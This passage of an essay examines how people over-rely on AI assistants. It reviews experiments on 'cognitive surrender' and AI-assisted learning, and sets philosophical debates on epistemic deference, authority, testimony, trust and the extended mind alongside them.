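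People accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The first figure is widely quoted but overstates the assistant's influence, because some of those people would have got the puzzle wrong without it. A comparison with people who had no assistant is more informative. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, reports that accuracy was higher than in that group when the assistant's advice was correct and lower when it was faulty. People who consulted the assistant also became more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

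This is direct evidence of overreliance. It is also evidence of surrender if people gave the answers little scrutiny, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they checked and were fooled or never checked. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected 42% of faulty advice when they had an incentive to be accurate, up from 20%. At least some people, then, could catch the mistakes but hadn't bothered to without the incentive, so they lacked the disposition to think critically rather than the ability. But even with the incentive, participants accepted more than half of the faulty advice, and some of them may have found the puzzles too hard.

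People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, as were those who enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave did not assign these traits, so the pattern does not show that trust itself causes the errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice from an AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they stand to gain from being accurate.

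Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzle experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. The researchers planted the errors, so the rate at which participants accepted them does not measure how often an ordinary assistant misleads people. The puzzles are also unusual because they are built to suggest a wrong answer. An office manager asking about a contract clause, for example, has no tempting wrong answer of her own to resist and often has no way to work out the right one.

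### When and how the help comes

The other half of the MIT swap suggests that timing may matter. People who had written three essays unaided and then used ChatGPT showed increased brain connectivity and remembered their work well. Green called this the opposite of what you might expect if chatbots simply reduce engagement, and Kosmyna suggested to Scientific American that it may matter when learners first get the tool. Perhaps students who already have their own view of a question compare it with what the chatbot offers. But there were very few participants, and they were writing about a familiar topic. In a proper test, everyone would get the same amount of help, some before their own attempt and others after it, and then all would be examined without it.

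In experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mostly requested answers later solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who said they asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%, which suggests but does not prove that hints are harmless.

But participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it at all, had much the same experience as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the problems. Not using the assistant would not have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest contained only three easy problems. People who asked for hints may also have started with an advantage, though a smaller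 one.

In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, summarised by Liu and colleagues, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version set up as a tutor to support students' own work reduced the harm but did not remove it.

Liu and colleagues doubt that such measures go far enough. They expect tutors that ask questions instead of answering them to help only "at the margins", because the temptation to get a complete answer is always present. They did not test such a tutor, however, and list it as an open question. They want developers to train assistants to protect people's long-term abilities. The fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues gives some reason to be more hopeful about modest changes, since feedback alone on how much help people had been requesting improved their results on the unaided test.

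## When philosophers think it is reasonable to defer to an AI

Believing an assistant's wrong answer is a mistake, but perhaps a reasonable one, as when a patient takes the wrong tablets on a good doctor's advice. Philosophers developed most of their views on deference by thinking about doctors, scientists and priests, and their arguments only partly apply to AI.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe something without having any evidence for it herself, if she has good reason to think an expert has such evidence. This holds even if she could not follow the evidence. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with uninformed and unreliable beliefs, so "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Scientists also depend on each other in this way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with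 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

The argument works only if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. If the office manager asks a solicitor about her cleaning contract, she can point to the solicitor's qualification, professional body and fear of a negligence claim. If she asks an AI assistant, she mostly has her experience of its earlier answers, few of which she could check.

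### Replacing one's own reasons

Hardwig's argument does not settle what a person should do with any reasons of her own. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the view that an authority's belief should replace those reasons, which philosophers call preemption. On this view, someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out myself. In the same way, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry, even though she still knows she is late.

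Zagzebski adapted this idea, along with an argument about track records, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If an adviser is right more often than you are, following your own view some of the time leads to more mistakes than following the adviser every time, because you make mistakes at your own higher rate whenever you side with yourself.

A numerical example shows how far this argument goes. An AI answers yes/no questions and is right 95% of the time, while the user is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on questions that the user gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, we would expect these results:

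| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 19 |
| AI wrong | 4 | 1 |

The user and the AI disagree on 23 questions, and the AI is right on 19 of those, or about 83%. A user who always defers makes 5 mistakes, one who always overrides the AI makes 20, and one who tosses a coin over each disagreement makes 12 or 13 on average. Raz is right that a user who knows nothing else should defer.

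But the 23 disagreements also contain 4 of the AI's 5 errors. When the user and the AI agree, the answer is right 76 times out of 77. If the user takes the disputed questions to someone who can settle them, she ends up with one mistake instead of five. A user who no longer forms her own view still gets 95 answers right, but she can't use disagreements to decide which answers to check, so she would have to check all 100 to catch the same errors.

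The warning also depends on the user and the AI making their errors independently. If both have learned from the same misleading websites, she might be wrong on three of the AI's five errors rather than one, and disagreement would flag only two. Reading the AI's answer before forming her own view could have the same effect.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that preemption leaves a person with no way to notice that an authority is wrong. She imagines a pastor who tells a member of his church that women are morally inferior to men. The listener knows enough about men and women to see that the claim is absurd, but preemption forbids weighing the claim against that knowledge. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can make someone stop regarding the speaker as an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey answers that a person who keeps testing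 an authority's claims against what she knows is already weighing them.

Lackey also points out that the track-record argument supports following an authority, which doesn't require discarding one's own reasons. A person who keeps those reasons but always lets the authority's word outweigh them would give the same answers as someone who discards them. Lackey argues that a person could do even better by following the authority except when certain that it is wrong.

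That exception is risky because people can also feel certain of wrong answers, such as the tempting ones in puzzles like those Shaw and Nave used. Overriding the AI because of that feeling would add mistakes. In the example above, overriding helps only on questions where the user is herself more than 95% reliable, as she may well be about what her own firm agreed with the cleaners. When she disagrees with the AI, checking the answer is safer than overruling it.

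Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a narrower version of preemption. If a trustworthy colleague tells you that red lamps are lighting some objects, their red appearance, however vivid, is no longer evidence of their colour. Similarly, Grundmann argues, an expert's judgement cancels a layperson's own evidence on the topic, because the expert has probably already considered that evidence and handled it better. The cancelled evidence can still make the expert's claim feel absurd, which answers part of Lackey's objection, but the layperson should not act on that feeling. She can still reject the claim for reasons outside the expert's field.

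This defence holds only if the layperson has no reason to think she has evidence the expert lacks. A person consulting an assistant often has such evidence, because the assistant may have little information about her situation beyond what she typed. The manager has the rest of the contract and her emails with the cleaning company, and she knows which country she is in. A careful solicitor would have asked about all of these. Even on Grundmann's view, an assistant's answer should replace a user's own reasons less often than a solicitor's should.

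In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) describes complete deference to an adviser as treating her as a "guru", which roughly means believing what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. A user can apply this standard to an AI assistant by typing in the extra evidence and asking again, but this only helps if the new answer reflects the evidence rather than what the user seems to want to hear.

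### Whether an AI can be an authority

Zagzebski's theory does not obviously exclude machines. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities, because people use them in place of their own judgement. Believing something because a person tells you so also requires trusting that the person is sincere.

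Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities", and Lange (2025) develops the idea in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If authority means being reliably better placed to find the truth, a system might have it without having beliefs or intending to communicate. Other philosophers require more. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, argues that AI systems cannot be genuine experts and can have at most weak authority in some contexts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility.

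Part of this dispute is about the word "authority". The AI in the numerical example is right on 19 of the 23 disputed questions whether or not it counts as an authority, and the user has the same reason to believe it either way. Responsibility matters more when we ask who should answer for a mistake.

Lange accepts that some systems qualify but thinks preemption is especially risky with them. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered their own reasons, and it may not show the hesitation that would make them doubt a human expert. Lange's alternative is to defer by default but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

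- The question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The office manager could handle some of these, since she could ask a solicitor and she knows facts about her firm that she left out of her question. She would find it harder to tell whether the question is outside the assistant's validated domain. A general-purpose assistant will answer questions about almost anything, and she is unlikely to find a test of how well it handles cleaning contracts in her country.

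In 2025, Lange thought that few systems would easily meet the standard for authority, which includes sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing reliability checks and some way for users to notice problems. Narrow medical-imaging systems came closest. Better models make the accuracy requirement easier to meet, but someone still has to keep checking that they are reliable.

Lange also claims that this approach would limit the loss of expertise, because users would have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. This is optimistic, since telling people they should stay alert doesn't keep them alert. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, most participants who had an assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers.

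### Errors that many users share

Deferring can be the best policy for each user and still make a group worse off. Suppose seven people each answer yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority will be right about 97% of the time, because four or more of them are rarely wrong on the same question. If all seven defer to one AI that is right 95% of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, but the majority's falls from about 97% to 95%. They also lose split votes as a warning that the majority may be wrong.

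This example exaggerates what a group loses, because real people's errors are rarely independent. Colleagues read the same newspapers and learn from the same teachers. But a popular assistant could spread the same error much further. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. They don't all use the same system, but if two colleagues do, the second may only be repeating what the first has already heard from it.

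Lackey's model of good deference is a jury that hears experts from both sides and weighs what they say. This works much less well if both experts have consulted the same assistant. Individual users can do little about this, so Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, proposes organisational rules and legislation as well as norms for individuals.

### Testimony without a speaker

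Unlike a thermometer, an assistant produces sentences, and people usually learn from sentences by taking someone's word for something. Philosophers disagree about what that involves. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) describes one group who think that telling someone something is more than supplying evidence. The speaker also gives an assurance, as if adding "Take my word for it!", and accepts responsibility for defending the claim. If a colleague tells the manager that the clause is unenforceable and her boss objects, she can refer him to the colleague.

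On this view, an assistant's reply does not seem to be testimony, because the assistant cannot take responsibility for it and the company behind the assistant typically warns users to check its answers. Many definitions of testimony also require an intention to communicate, which current systems probably lack. Everyday language hides this difficulty. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already treats the program as a speaker.

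An AI assistant has a better claim to deference if a source only needs to be reliable. Lackey describes a creationist teacher who reliably teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although her faith prevents her from believing it. If the pupils can learn this from her, a source need not believe what it passes on. But the case doesn't show that responsibility is unnecessary, because the teacher intends to tell her pupils something and their parents can complain to her.

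We could instead treat the assistant as an instrument, like a thermometer, which people learn from without assuming that it vouches for anything. But a thermometer measures one quantity with a known margin of error, while an assistant's accuracy varies with the subject and sometimes with the wording of the question. An assistant's replies can also be true but misleading, which temperature readings seldom are. Some philosophers therefore favour a third category, technology-based belief, for what people learn from sentences that no human wrote.

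These classifications matter most when a user passes the answer on. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer based only on the word of a competent colleague, without having seen the test results. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis but argues that she should not flatly assert it as his doctor, because she cannot answer questions about it. A solicitor who repeats an assistant's view of a contract to a client would be in the same position, even if the view were correct.

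### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". A person who trusts someone accepts the risk of being betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, could rely on his regular walks as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. By this standard, people can rely on an AI assistant but cannot properly trust it.

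Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that the prevailing account of trust in science does not cover scientists' current dependence on AI tools whose workings nobody can fully inspect. On this account, which philosophers largely accept, scientists who depend on work they cannot check need to trust the people who did it, and only agents whom others can hold accountable can be trusted in this way. Löschke, in *Credible LLMs*, suggests judging language models by their credibility instead of their trustworthiness.

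C. Thi Nguyen has a different account, in which trust is an unquestioning attitude that people can have toward objects. A climber trusts her rope if she has stopped wondering whether it will hold, which lets her concentrate on the climb. Nobody could get through a day questioning everything, but a person who has stopped questioning something may not notice when it fails.

Nguyen's account seems more useful for understanding how people treat AI assistants. A manager may sincerely say she doesn't trust a computer program and still never question its answers. People's reported confidence in AI, as in the survey by Lee and colleagues, may therefore be an imperfect guide to whether they question it.

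It can still be reasonable not to question each answer. A climber inspects her rope before she sets off and then stops thinking about it. Likewise, the manager whose solicitor had checked thirty similar answers could accept the next one without checking it line by line. Jäger adds that trust comes in degrees, so a person can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance completely.

### Autonomy and understanding

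Few philosophers defend the view that epistemic autonomy means self-reliance, which would imply that anyone who depends on an assistant gives up some autonomy. Elizabeth Fricker, quoted in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, wrote that a person who tried to live by an ideal of self-reliance would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* also treats the idea that autonomy requires intellectual independence as a misconception.

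Zagzebski understands autonomy as self-governance, and argues that a self-governing person will sometimes believe on authority because she sees this as the best way to reach the truth. On this view, people can depend on others and still be autonomous if they manage that dependence well. A manager who asks an AI assistant about contracts because she has found that it handles them well is governing her beliefs. She is not governing them if she asks only because the assistant is open on her screen, even if she gets the same answer.

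Even well-managed deference may be inadequate for some questions. Baril suggests that working out one's own moral and religious beliefs, and understanding the reasons for them, is an important part of living well. Someone who asks an assistant whether to forgive her brother might get excellent advice and still lack something she needed from thinking it through herself.

What she lacks may be understanding. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring caused their house to burn down. The boy now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand it, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Understanding requires him to grasp how the facts fit together, and many philosophers think that nobody can do this for him. (Jäger notes that some dispute such a sharp contrast with knowledge.)

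Assistants readily produce explanations, and good ones can help. Jäger describes a "Socratic authority", who helps people see how their own reasons bear on a question instead of asking them to adopt a conclusion. Teachers often do this because they want pupils to see where they went wrong. Preemption suits this kind of authority badly because it requires pupils to set their own reasons aside.

Lackey also prefers to treat experts as advisers, whom people can judge partly by how clearly they explain things and how patiently they answer questions. These are poor tests for an AI assistant, which can explain a wrong answer as clearly and patiently as a right one. Lackey requires advisers to be reliable too, but users who cannot assess an assistant's reliability will have to judge it by its clarity and patience.

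### The extended-mind reply

Andy Clark and David Chalmers would question this debate's assumption that an assistant is outside the user's mind. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), they imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for other people, so its contents are among his beliefs. Clark extended this approach to AI in "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), arguing that humans have always built thinking systems that combine their brains with tools.

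If they are right, tests of unaided performance could be misleading. Taking away a person's assistant to test how well she thinks might be unfair, just as it would be unfair to take away Otto's notebook to test what he knows. This is a good reason not to treat every drop in unaided performance as a loss, but it is less persuasive for a trainee solicitor, who will need to judge the assistant's work and not just have access to it.

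The comparison with Otto is also limited because he wrote the entries himself and had already accepted them, whereas an assistant's reply may be a claim that its user has never considered. Clark and Chalmers mention this past acceptance as a feature of Otto's case, but are unsure whether it is essential. They also stress that Otto automatically believes what he reads in the notebook. This is sensible when he wrote the notebook himself, but accepting an assistant's new judgements in the same way comes close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. The extended-mind argument therefore supports offloading memory better than it supports handing over judgement, and Clark wants people to learn when to trust what AI produces.

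Counting an assistant as part of someone's mind would not make its answers more reliable, since ordinary memory is part of the mind and is often wrong. It also would not excuse the user from responsibility for mistakes. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand over some of their thinking to AI built into their bodies remain just as responsible for mistakes in the finished work, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the AI's designers.
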